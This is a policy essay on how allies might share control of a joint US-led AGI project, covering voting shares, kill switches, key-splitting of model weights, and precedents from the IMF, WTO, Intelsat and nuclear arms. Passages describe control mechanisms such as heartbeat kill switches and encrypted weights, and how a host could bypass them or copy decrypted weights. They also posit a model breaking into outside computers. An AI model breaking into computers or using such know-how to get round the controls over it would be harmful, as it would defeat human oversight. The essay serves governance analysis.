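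*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), in the Federal Register, gives the full list, which ranges from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The administration objected to these bodies' cost and to their work on subjects such as climate and gender. Hardly any of them can issue a binding ruling against a member, so the United States was not leaving mainly to avoid courts that had ruled against it.

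The most important US withdrawal, from the UN's 1992 climate convention, takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. The United States will then no longer have to report its emissions. Its withdrawals from other bodies have continued since January. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reports that in September 2026 it left a European body that monitors corruption, which only Russia and Belarus had left before.

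GZERO Media argues that the administration opposes institutions it cannot influence and values those it can, such as the IMF. This fits most of the list, but the United States also remains in bodies where it has only one vote. American officials said they would stay active in standard-setting organisations where the country competes with China. Novinite's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Organizations* names three of them, including the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping.

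### The shipping plan

The United States had already shown its influence in the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In April 2025, IMO members voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft plan to cut emissions from ships. It combined fuel standards with charges on ships that exceeded a set level of emissions. Some of the money would reward cleaner ships, and some would help vulnerable countries. The rules would apply to ships responsible for more than 85% of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

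The members met again in October 2025 to vote on adopting the plan, which required two-thirds of the votes. Before the meeting, the Trump administration threatened to impose port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties on governments that supported it. Saudi Arabia then proposed to adjourn for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

If five of the 57 governments had voted the other way, the meeting would have continued. The American threats could easily have changed that many votes, but so could lobbying by oil exporters, who had their own reasons to oppose the plan. The plan's 49 supporters were far short of two-thirds, so it might have failed even without the adjournment. Stone expects a leading state to find an assembly harder to influence than an executive. Here the United States pressured an assembly by threatening its members individually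 with penalties unrelated to the IMO's rules.

The plan has survived so far. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon it, but members kept the text unchanged at their next meeting (The National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). After talks in September, observers thought that at least two-thirds of the states supported a central system for charging ships (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, 2026). But in November several delegations argued that the treaty the plan would amend does not allow compulsory payments (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026).

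On 4 December 2026, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) again postponed adopting the plan to decarbonize ships, this time until October 2027. By then they may have replaced it with a weaker plan that starts more gradually and raises less money, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, said it was prepared to go to international courts. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries" and says most members backed the core of the plan. The institute is an environmental group that supports the plan, so it has some reason to emphasise the majority.

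The United States has good reason to fight this plan from inside the IMO. If it left, its ships would still have to follow the rules in other countries' ports, but it would lose its vote on those rules. Acting outside the institution is a much weaker option here than it was over Iraq.

### The disputes that never happen

How often strong states obey rulings is a poor measure of restraint because it leaves out the disputes that never arise. If a government drops a planned tariff because its lawyers warn that it would lose at the WTO, the court has restrained a leading state, but there is no dispute to count. The cases that reach a judge are more likely to be those in which the government misjudged the law or cared enough to risk losing.

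A powerful state can also use its influence before a case is brought. A small country that sells most of its goods to the United States may decide not to sue, or may negotiate instead. In February 2026, for example, Indonesia promised in a trade agreement with Washington to address American complaints about its import rules, some of which the WTO had ruled against years before. The United States won a promise by bargaining outside the WTO that it had not won through the ruling. If a country makes such a deal before anyone sues, the WTO never issues a ruling.

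The compliance rate can be very misleading. Suppose that a strong state considers 100 illegal tariffs. In the first case, it drops 80 because it expects to lose in court. It imposes the other 20, loses all 20 cases and removes 8 of the tariffs. Its compliance rate is only 40%, but the court has stopped 88 of the 100 tariffs. In the second case, the state imposes all 100, and 90 go unchallenged because the victims are too afraid to sue. It loses the other 10 cases and removes 8 tariffs. Its compliance rate is 80%, but the court has stopped only 8 tariffs.

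Governments also choose which courts can judge them. The United States accepted binding rulings on trade, where it expected to win many of the cases it brought. It withdrew its general consent to be sued at the International Court of Justice once it faced a judgment about the use of force. So even a complete list of rulings would include few on the matters that leading states care about most.

One way around this problem is to compare how a state behaves before and after a court stops working. In 2018 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on steel, and in December 2022 WTO panels ruled against it, as they had against Bush's. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear the case, and kept the tariff, which Trump doubled in 2025. Bush had lifted his tariff in 2003, which suggests that a working appeals court made a difference. But the United States defended the later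 tariff on grounds of national security, which it says the WTO has no right to judge, so it might have defied a final ruling too. Trump also kept the tariff when the EU retaliated within months in 2018, without waiting for a ruling, so Bush may simply have been more willing to yield to pressure.

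## Would the leading state have more control over a joint AGI project?

No joint AGI project exists, so we can only compare plans for one with the record of older institutions. In September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that this will be the main focus when Britain chairs the G20. But companies and countries would still build AI separately under shared standards. Trump dismissed even worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

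Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes much further, proposing that the United States and eight allies build AGI together through a body modelled on Intelsat. The table compares such a project with the older bodies on the features that most affected who prevailed in them.

| Question | Older bodies | Joint AGI project |
|---|---|---|
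| Could the leading state go it alone? | The US could have built satellites or a space station without partners | American companies are already trying to build AGI |
| Who physically holds the critical asset? | Each Space Station partner holds its own modules | Probably whoever runs the data centres |
| Does the leading state need others' supplies? | Hardly at Intelsat, but the Station needed Russian engines | Yes, for chips, memory and chip-making machines |
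| How often are the stakes very high? | At the IMF, in occasional major crises | Perhaps in most major decisions |
| How fast must members decide? | In hours for Mexico's loan, over years for CERN's colliders | Perhaps in days |
| Can the others reverse a broken promise? | Sometimes, after months or years | Perhaps not once AGI exists |

Only the leading state's need for foreign supplies clearly favours its partners. Their degree of control would depend largely on whether that need is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to outweigh the other factors.

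### What the United States already has

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of that year five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend around $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP.

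The other likely members have much weaker alternatives. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power. In its default scenario, the share rises to 8% in 2028, then falls to slightly above 5% by 2031. After the dispute over Symphonie, European governments needed six years to get their own rocket flying, and a European AGI programme might not have that long.

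Many of the leading researchers also work for American companies, though not always in America. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a usable copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Companies currently hold the weights of the best American models, and the US government does not. Forethought's plan would also leave development to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But the government has already shown that it can tell these companies who may use their models.

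On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it considered a minor problem. It disagreed with the order but complied, which required disabling both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers of its kind.

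An order like this would badly damage a joint project in American data centres. Dutch or Japanese staff could lose access to the model they were building before the project's board could meet. A treaty could exempt the project, but the precedents are discouraging. The Space Station agreement lets each partner withhold technical data under its own laws, and according to Forethought's study of Intelsat, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems.

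The administration has also relied on requests, asking OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC later reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although the White House called participation voluntary (summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

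### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, ideally before the developers release them. It has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it relies on the companies' goodwill.

On 24 September 2026 Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official gave Politico two reasons: the administration wanted to secure American systems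 before sharing the models with partners, and the developers are "American companies."

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute did get to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The security argument has some merit, because if a model is good at finding flaws in software, testing it first gives the US government time to fix its own systems. But it is less clear why a close ally's testers should have to wait, since they could have helped find the danger. The companies' nationality is a much broader reason, because it would apply to any partner and any American model.

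The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its policy (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, but he credited a summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

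Britain had no treaty right to the models and had not paid for them, so the dispute is only a rough guide to a joint project. Breaking a promise to a paying member would have embarrassed Washington more. Britain also got its access back within 17 days, which shows an ally can sometimes persuade the United States. Still, Britain's institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, and some American evaluators use its testing software. If even that institute needs Washington's permission, most other governments would be in a weaker position. When asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent it was.

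### How often would the leading state claim an emergency?

In Stone's bargain, the leading state overrides the rules only in emergencies, which are fairly rare at the IMF. The members of an AGI project would have to decide when to train a more powerful model, who should get it, whether armed forces could use it, and what to do if someone stole the weights or the model behaved dangerously. The US government could plausibly call any of these decisions a matter of national security.

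The United States has already made a similar argument about routine releases. The official who spoke to Politico said that reviewing models before foreign partners got them had been American policy for "every new frontier model". Such a rule would give the leading state priority every time, so the other members would not get the long periods of normal operation that make Stone's bargain worthwhile for them.

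The need for speed would also strengthen the leading state's control. The IMF's directors had an afternoon to study the enlarged loan to Mexico, but if a new model began breaking into outside computers, the people running the data centre would have to act before anyone could brief representatives of nine governments. Some of the evidence would probably be secret too, so the other members would struggle to tell a real emergency from an exaggerated one.

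But an AGI project would also involve many slower decisions, such as how to divide costs, award contracts and set prices. Members of ITER and Intelsat fought hard over these issues, and partners could win real concessions on them. The AGI project's members might also agree in many emergencies, since none of them would want to lose control of a dangerous system.

### What the partners could withhold

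The United States did not need its partners' technology for Intelsat, but it does for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that these chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals and tools.

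Forethought suggests that these countries could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead, unless they got a share of control. One country might be enough, because chips need both Dutch machines and a factory that can use them, whereas the Europeans at Intelsat could block important decisions only if they stayed united. A halt in deliveries from TSMC would be felt within months. A halt in deliveries of Dutch machines would take longer to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already had, at least until these needed servicing.

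Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country's own computing power was growing at that rate and it stopped receiving new chips, after one year it would have 1/3.3, or about 30%, of the computing power it had expected to have, and after two years about 9%. A government that thought it was racing China to AGI would take the threat of such a halt very seriously.

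The suppliers would also suffer heavily if they carried out such a threat. American companies are their best customers for AI hardware, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all depend on the United States for military protection. ASML's machines contain important American parts. The Netherlands has kept its most advanced machines out of China since 2019, partly because Washington pressed it to, which suggests the Dutch may be more vulnerable to American pressure than the United States is to Dutch pressure. Japan gave up its plan for an Asian Monetary Fund when Washington objected, and it might be just as cautious about chips.

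Taiwan has the most to withhold, but Forethought excludes it from the founding members to make China more likely to join the project. Taiwan could join later with fewer rights. It would be odd for partners to rely on Taiwanese chips as their main source of leverage while Taiwan had little say in how to use that leverage.

### How long would this leverage last?

Cutting off supplies would slow the growth of American computing power but would not remove chips already in American data centres. The United States may need that growth most before the project reaches AGI. Afterwards, it could run the finished model on the chips it had. Forethought acknowledges in its study of Intelsat that American dependence on allies could end once the country owned enough chips to develop AGI, or if it built its own chip industry. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

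The leverage might fade gradually, because chips wear out and the first AGI may need far more of them before it can do much of the world's work. If a rival were only months behind, the United States would also want new chips to stay ahead. AGI could help American companies design factories and machines, but the companies would still have to build them. For nearly nine years, Russia was the only partner that could carry crews to the Space Station. Partners in an AGI project would probably keep their leverage for less time, though nobody knows how much less.

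The other members would also have less time to respond if the leading state broke its promises. EU governments had time to threaten retaliation before Bush gave up the steel tariffs, and the IMF's members were able to repeal the systemic exemption six years after adopting it. In both cases, the stronger side still needed something from the others. Forethought warns that the United States might take full control of the project's data centres after creating AGI. If the United States no longer needed foreign chips, the other members could protest or leave, but leaving would not get them a copy of the weights.

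Even a promise to renegotiate might help the partners less than it did at Intelsat. Forethought's draft treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The United States accepted weaker terms at Intelsat after it had made the decisions it cared about most. In an AGI project, the stakes might still be rising when the talks began, and the partners might have little left to withhold.

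### Why governments might join anyway

The invented numbers from the earlier explanation of Stone's bargain illustrate how these differences would affect a government's choice. In that example, the other members get 4 in an ordinary period, −6 when the leading state overrides the rules, and 1 if the leading state stays outside. If half of all periods are now emergencies, membership gives them 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1 on average. That is less than 1, so they stay out.

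But other countries could hardly go on as before if someone else were building AGI. Forethought says that countries left out of an American project would lose nearly all control over AGI and its benefits, and at worst face "total disempowerment". If exclusion is worth −5 to them, they would join even if membership were worth −1. They would accept overrides in up to 90% of periods, because the value of membership, 4 − 10*p*, stays above −5 until *p* reaches 0.9.

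Governments might rush to join a project over which they had almost no control, because the leading state's own progress towards AGI had made staying out worse, not because it had offered them a better deal. They would be better off than if they were excluded, but worse off than before anyone came close to AGI. A long list of members would therefore be very weak evidence that they shared control.

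In a hypothetical example, the leading state gets a payoff of 4 in an ordinary period and 7 in an emergency, when it overrides the rules. If half of all periods are emergencies, it averages 5.5. If it had to obey the rules, it would get −20 in each emergency and average −8. If it can get 3 alone, it joins only a body that it can override. If AGI raises the payoff from acting alone to 6, it does not join at all. But if its partners could push that payoff below −8 by cutting off chips, the leading state would do better to join even a body whose rules it had to obey. In this example, the threat of a cutoff could make shared control real rather than nominal, provided that the leading state believed the threat.

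Bad publicity and similar penalties would also work less well than in the original example. The penalty for each override still has to be more than 3, but the leading state now leaves if the penalty is above 5 instead of 13, because 5.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 3. Members would have much less room to punish the leading state without driving it out.

A permanent takeover would be even harder to deter. Suppose the leading state could seize the project after AGI and get 7 in every later period, instead of an average of 5.5 as a member. The extra 1.5 per period would outweigh a single penalty of 5 by the fourth period. But if the leading state still needed new chips from the others, they could cut off its supply, which could reduce the value of the seized project to below 5.5 and make remaining a member the better choice.

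## Which rules and safeguards would give the other members real control?

The other members of a joint AGI project would need to secure their share of control before the United States stopped depending on their chips and machines. "Intelsat for AGI", Forethought's plan for the United States and eight allies, is unusually concrete about how the allies might do this. Its author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it gives exact shares and majorities, so we can work out who could pass or block a decision.

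### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Five of the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. The United States would get 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

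Equity determines voting power, except that companies and individuals get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. The four allies that share intelligence with the United States could do it together, and so could the four chip suppliers. The United States would need the support of five allies, including at least one from each group. It would also need votes from other members, because if the eight allies divided their 15% equally, the United States and five of them would have about 61% of the votes, some five points short. All nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough.

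The other members would together hold at most 48% of the vote, so they could stop some of what the United States wanted but could never pass anything it opposed.

Major decisions include which company develops the AGI, what limits the members put on its values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The allies' power to block these decisions gives them real control, because the project could not deploy a model until six founders agreed. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, but here the rule helps the United States, which could vote down any action against itself if it broke the treaty, much as it vetoed enforcement of the Nicaragua judgment. Starting a new training run is not listed as a major decision, although the safety policy for AI development would need two-thirds of the votes.

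### How 52% could become 67.5%

Shares bought by companies and individuals carry no votes, so each one increases the weight of the shares that do. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77 shares in every 100 would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, giving it more than two-thirds of the votes by itself.

Companies and individuals would need to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen, which seems unlikely if many governments want to invest. But the 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and some of these countries would not be members. If none of the 10% carried votes, companies and individuals would need to buy only 12 points.

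| Who buys the 23% | US share of votes if the 10% carries votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Governments buy half, companies and individuals half | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies and individuals buy all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The table leaves non-voting shares out of the total, but the proposal does not specify whether they should count. If they do, the United States stays at 52%. The project would also sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares have no votes, the United States could start with 67.5% before any outsider invests.

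If the United States held two-thirds of the votes, only the rule that six founders must agree would restrain it. The draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could therefore amend the treaty alone.

Even if the United States had only 52%, the allies would be much weaker under the draft treaty. The eight allies and all the countries in good standing would together have 25% of the votes. To block a decision, they would need more than another 8.3% from outside investors, which might include China.

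The omission may be a slip, because the proposal says that major decisions should put "meaningful constraints" on American power. Members could easily correct it by writing the founders' rule into the treaty and applying it to amendments. They could also cap the American share of votes regardless of who buys equity, as Intelsat did in 1973.

### Who decides in the other proposals

Some proposals would leave the United States out. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose an institution for European countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each member would have a political representative on the board, with votes based partly on the member's investment. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. The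 report does not give percentages, so we cannot tell whether Germany or France could block a decision alone.

The board would appoint and could replace the executive director, who would run the institution from day to day. The authors want politicians on the board because they think a body that merely looked neutral would invite "backdoor influence". This would make governments' interests more visible, but it would not stop private lobbying. Governments also choose the IMF's directors, yet the US Treasury still phoned the Fund's management. Weaker members would probably benefit more from the two proposed boards of independent experts, which would report directly to the governments' representatives. One of these boards would audit the institution and publish part of its findings. Smaller members would then depend less on the management, or on the largest member, for information.

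Europeans would not have to fear American votes in this institution, but they would have to keep up with American companies. Its estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years, a small fraction of what the biggest American technology companies expected to spend on computing in 2026 alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for a partnership of "bridge powers", citing CERN and Airbus as precedents. The EU has taken only a small step in this direction with RAISE, a scheme for AI in science that the Centre for Future Generations hopes could become the new institution's research hub. But *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science Business, argues that the Commission's plans fall far short of what Europe needs.

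*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to train advanced AI, so the leading state, the United States, could not legally build AGI alone. The consortium would work at a single, highly secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, which would keep its computers off American territory. Its members would ban all other training above a set amount of computation. But each government would enforce the ban on its own companies, with other members checking, so an American government that changed its mind could let its companies start again.

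The paper gives no voting rule and leaves political feasibility aside. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight", which could mean one vote per country, votes weighted by population or something else. Miotti, one of the consortium's designers, now wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Even a ban might give great powers special rights. One draft treaty to halt superintelligence gives every country one vote in the full conference but reserves five of the 15 executive council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (*Article III*).

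The model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would rely on shareholders instead of a new international body. People and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more companies, probably American. A foreign country might own up to 20%. Managers would make most decisions, but the US government could still forbid them to develop or sell a product.

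Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. Bostrom gives the example of some shares having one vote each, some ten and some 1,000. If 1% of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

Bostrom mainly argues that property rights are better established than any rules governments might invent for AGI. Influential Americans who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. This might protect foreigners' profits fairly well, but it would do less to protect their access to the technology. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users without taking anyone's shares. Foreign governments could also regulate the company's products at home or, if its charter included a public mission, sue it in American courts. But in a dispute with the US government,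 they would mostly depend on American law.

### Kill switches

Votes would not help the allies if the United States took over the project's data centres. Forethought therefore wants the leaders of all nine founding countries to have access to kill switches for the data centres. It does not specify how many leaders would have to agree to use them. If one were enough, New Zealand alone could stop the project, and so could anyone who stole its codes.

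Bostrom describes a version that needs several countries to act together. Each country uses its own secret key to sign messages that it sends to the data centres at regular intervals, and the computers keep running only while they receive enough of these messages. For example, if there were nine countries and the computers needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut them down, so that only three messages arrived.

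A switch that shuts the computers down when they stop receiving certain messages is safer than one that waits for an order to stop, because a host government could defeat the second kind by cutting the cable. The drawback is that a hacker or a broken connection could also stop the project. And the host would still have the machines, so its engineers might be able to remove or bypass the mechanism unless the designers had built it deep into the chips.

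A kill switch lets members stop a project but not direct it. They could threaten to use it unless the United States changed course, but stopping the project would hurt them too. If China were close behind, they might not dare. The switch would also cover only the project's own computers. If the United States had copied the weights, it could run the model in the data centres of American companies.

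The proposal's author suspects that the United States would not accept the switches and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would protect the allies much less, since the American chips would keep working even if the allies destroyed theirs.

### Splitting the key

Forethought also wants to encrypt the weights so that nobody can read them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, could split the key into nine shares. Any six would be enough to recover the key, and anyone with fewer would learn nothing about it.

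A simpler case with three shares, any two of which are enough, shows how this works. Suppose the key is the number 7. We draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to *x* = 0, where they find 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can lead anywhere. For six of nine, we would use a curve that takes six points to determine. (Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic so that too few shares give no clue at all.)

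With such a key, the United States would need five allies to unlock the weights, and any four founders could prevent this by refusing. Unlike the voting rules, the key would also let six of the eight allies act without the United States, if they had a copy of the encrypted file. Washington would probably insist that its share always be one of the six, so that the allies could still block the United States but could not unlock the weights without it.

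This protects stored weights much better than weights in use, because chips need the weights in readable form to run or train a model. An AGI that worked around the clock would keep its weights decrypted on thousands of chips the whole time, and whoever controlled the building would have the best chance of copying them. Some chips make copying harder by decrypting data internally and hiding it from the rest of the machine, but the US government would have the time, money and physical access to attack them. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size.

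Encryption would therefore protect the allies best before the project first used a model, or during a pause. Once the United States had made a readable copy, the allies could not take it back by withholding their shares.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

The United States and its allies faced a similar problem around 1960, when American nuclear bombs were on allied aircraft in Europe. American law required the United States to keep custody of the bombs. But when members of Congress toured NATO bases in late 1960, they found West German fighter-bombers ready to take off with American bombs attached and a single American sentry on guard. The allied pilots could probably have left with the bombs despite America's legal custody.

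Britain had a stronger arrangement for the 60 American Thor missiles it hosted between 1958 and 1963. British crews operated the missiles, but neither government could use them alone, because a British officer's key was needed to start the launch and an American officer's key was needed to arm the warhead.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO's forces. Later versions, known as permissive action links, were built into the weapon's mechanism, and nobody could arm it without the right code. They protected the weapons much better than a sentry could, which suggests that members of an AGI project should prefer safeguards inside the chips to guards or promises.

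But the locks protected the leading state from its allies, whereas the other members of an AGI project would need protection from the leading state. The Thor keys did restrain the United States, but only for those 60 missiles. It had more than a thousand bombers of its own and could have fought a nuclear war without Britain's key. A kill switch that covered only the project's data centres would have the same weakness. Weights are also harder to control than warheads, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, so the owners may not notice.

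### Data centres in several countries

Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Combined with the divided key, this could give the allies more than a veto. If the United States seized the half on its territory, six allies could unlock a stored copy of the weights and keep running the model in their own countries. Bostrom similarly suggests that a foreign government could seize data centres on its own territory as a last resort.

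The United States would still be much stronger because it would have half of the project's computers as well as those of its own companies. The allies would average about 6% each and would have to cooperate. The draft treaty would also allow one ally to host the entire foreign half, and the other seven would then depend on that country instead. If an American company had built the model, Washington could order the company's staff to stop helping.

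Even so, the United States would gain less from a takeover if its allies kept a working AGI. They would need up-to-date copies of the weights and enough of their own engineers to run the model. But every extra site and copy gives spies another target. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this conflict between wide participation and security, and suggest letting many countries join while restricting who works on the most advanced research.

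### Courts and dates for new terms

An independent court could decide whether a member had broken the treaty. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism for settling disputes, alongside a political council and a joint AI laboratory. A court would suit slower disputes about contracts, profits or whether a country was in good standing. But the WTO took well over a year to rule on Bush's steel tariffs, and an AGI could permanently change the balance of power in that time.

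The WTO's experience suggests two improvements. Judges should stay in office until the members agree on replacements, so that no government can close the court by blocking appointments. Rulings should also have consequences that the losing side cannot veto. For instance, the founders could agree in advance to withhold their shares of the key from any member that defied an urgent order, though this would work only while that member still needed the key.

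A date for renegotiation is weaker protection, partly because the United States could reject any new terms it disliked. Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent arrangements but does not specify what happens if the members miss it. The members could give the United States a reason to negotiate by agreeing, for example, that its votes would fall to 40% unless a new treaty was in force by the deadline. They would also have to protect that clause from amendment, or a United States with two-thirds of the votes could delete it.

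Linking new terms to what the AI can do may work better. Petropoulos and colleagues want their institution to agree in advance on capability thresholds that would trigger extra checks, so that members do not have to design those checks during a crisis. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a related idea, in which the United States would pause advanced development for a month once AI crossed certain thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties. Under either plan, negotiations would happen earlier, while the allies probably still had something to offer. But members would have to agree on how to measure the thresholds, and the state running the data centres would see the results first.

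### Would the United States agree?

One objection is that a country able to build AGI alone would refuse to give its allies a kill switch. American policy in 2026 supports this view. Even the accord that the White House signed with six AI companies that September was voluntary and had no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The roughly 400 scientists in that article wanted an international body to set standards for containing dangerous AI and keep a register of security incidents, which is much less than joint control.

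Forethought replies that the allies need "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions". If the United States ran the project from day to day, it would give up less and the project would move faster. In return for what it did give up, the United States would get money, talented researchers and a secure supply of chips.

This answer is reasonable for some of the decisions. The draft treaty would forbid an AI that is loyal to any single country or person. Many Americans might want that rule for their own protection, since they cannot know who the next president will be. Sharing control over deployment would be much harder to accept. If officials believed that a new model would keep them ahead of China, they would not want four allies to be able to hold it back indefinitely, even if those allies could block few other decisions.

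A right to delay might be a workable compromise. For example, four founders could hold up a deployment for 30 days while their own experts tested the model. The United States could then go ahead if it publicly explained why. The allies would lose their veto over deployment but get time and information, and the United States would be more likely to keep a promise to wait a month than one that might make it lose the race.

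Forethought recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. They would have to agree on the few powers they most wanted. Having a copy of the model's weights and the computers to run it would probably be worth more to them than a larger share of the votes, because they could still use the model if the United States stopped following the rules.
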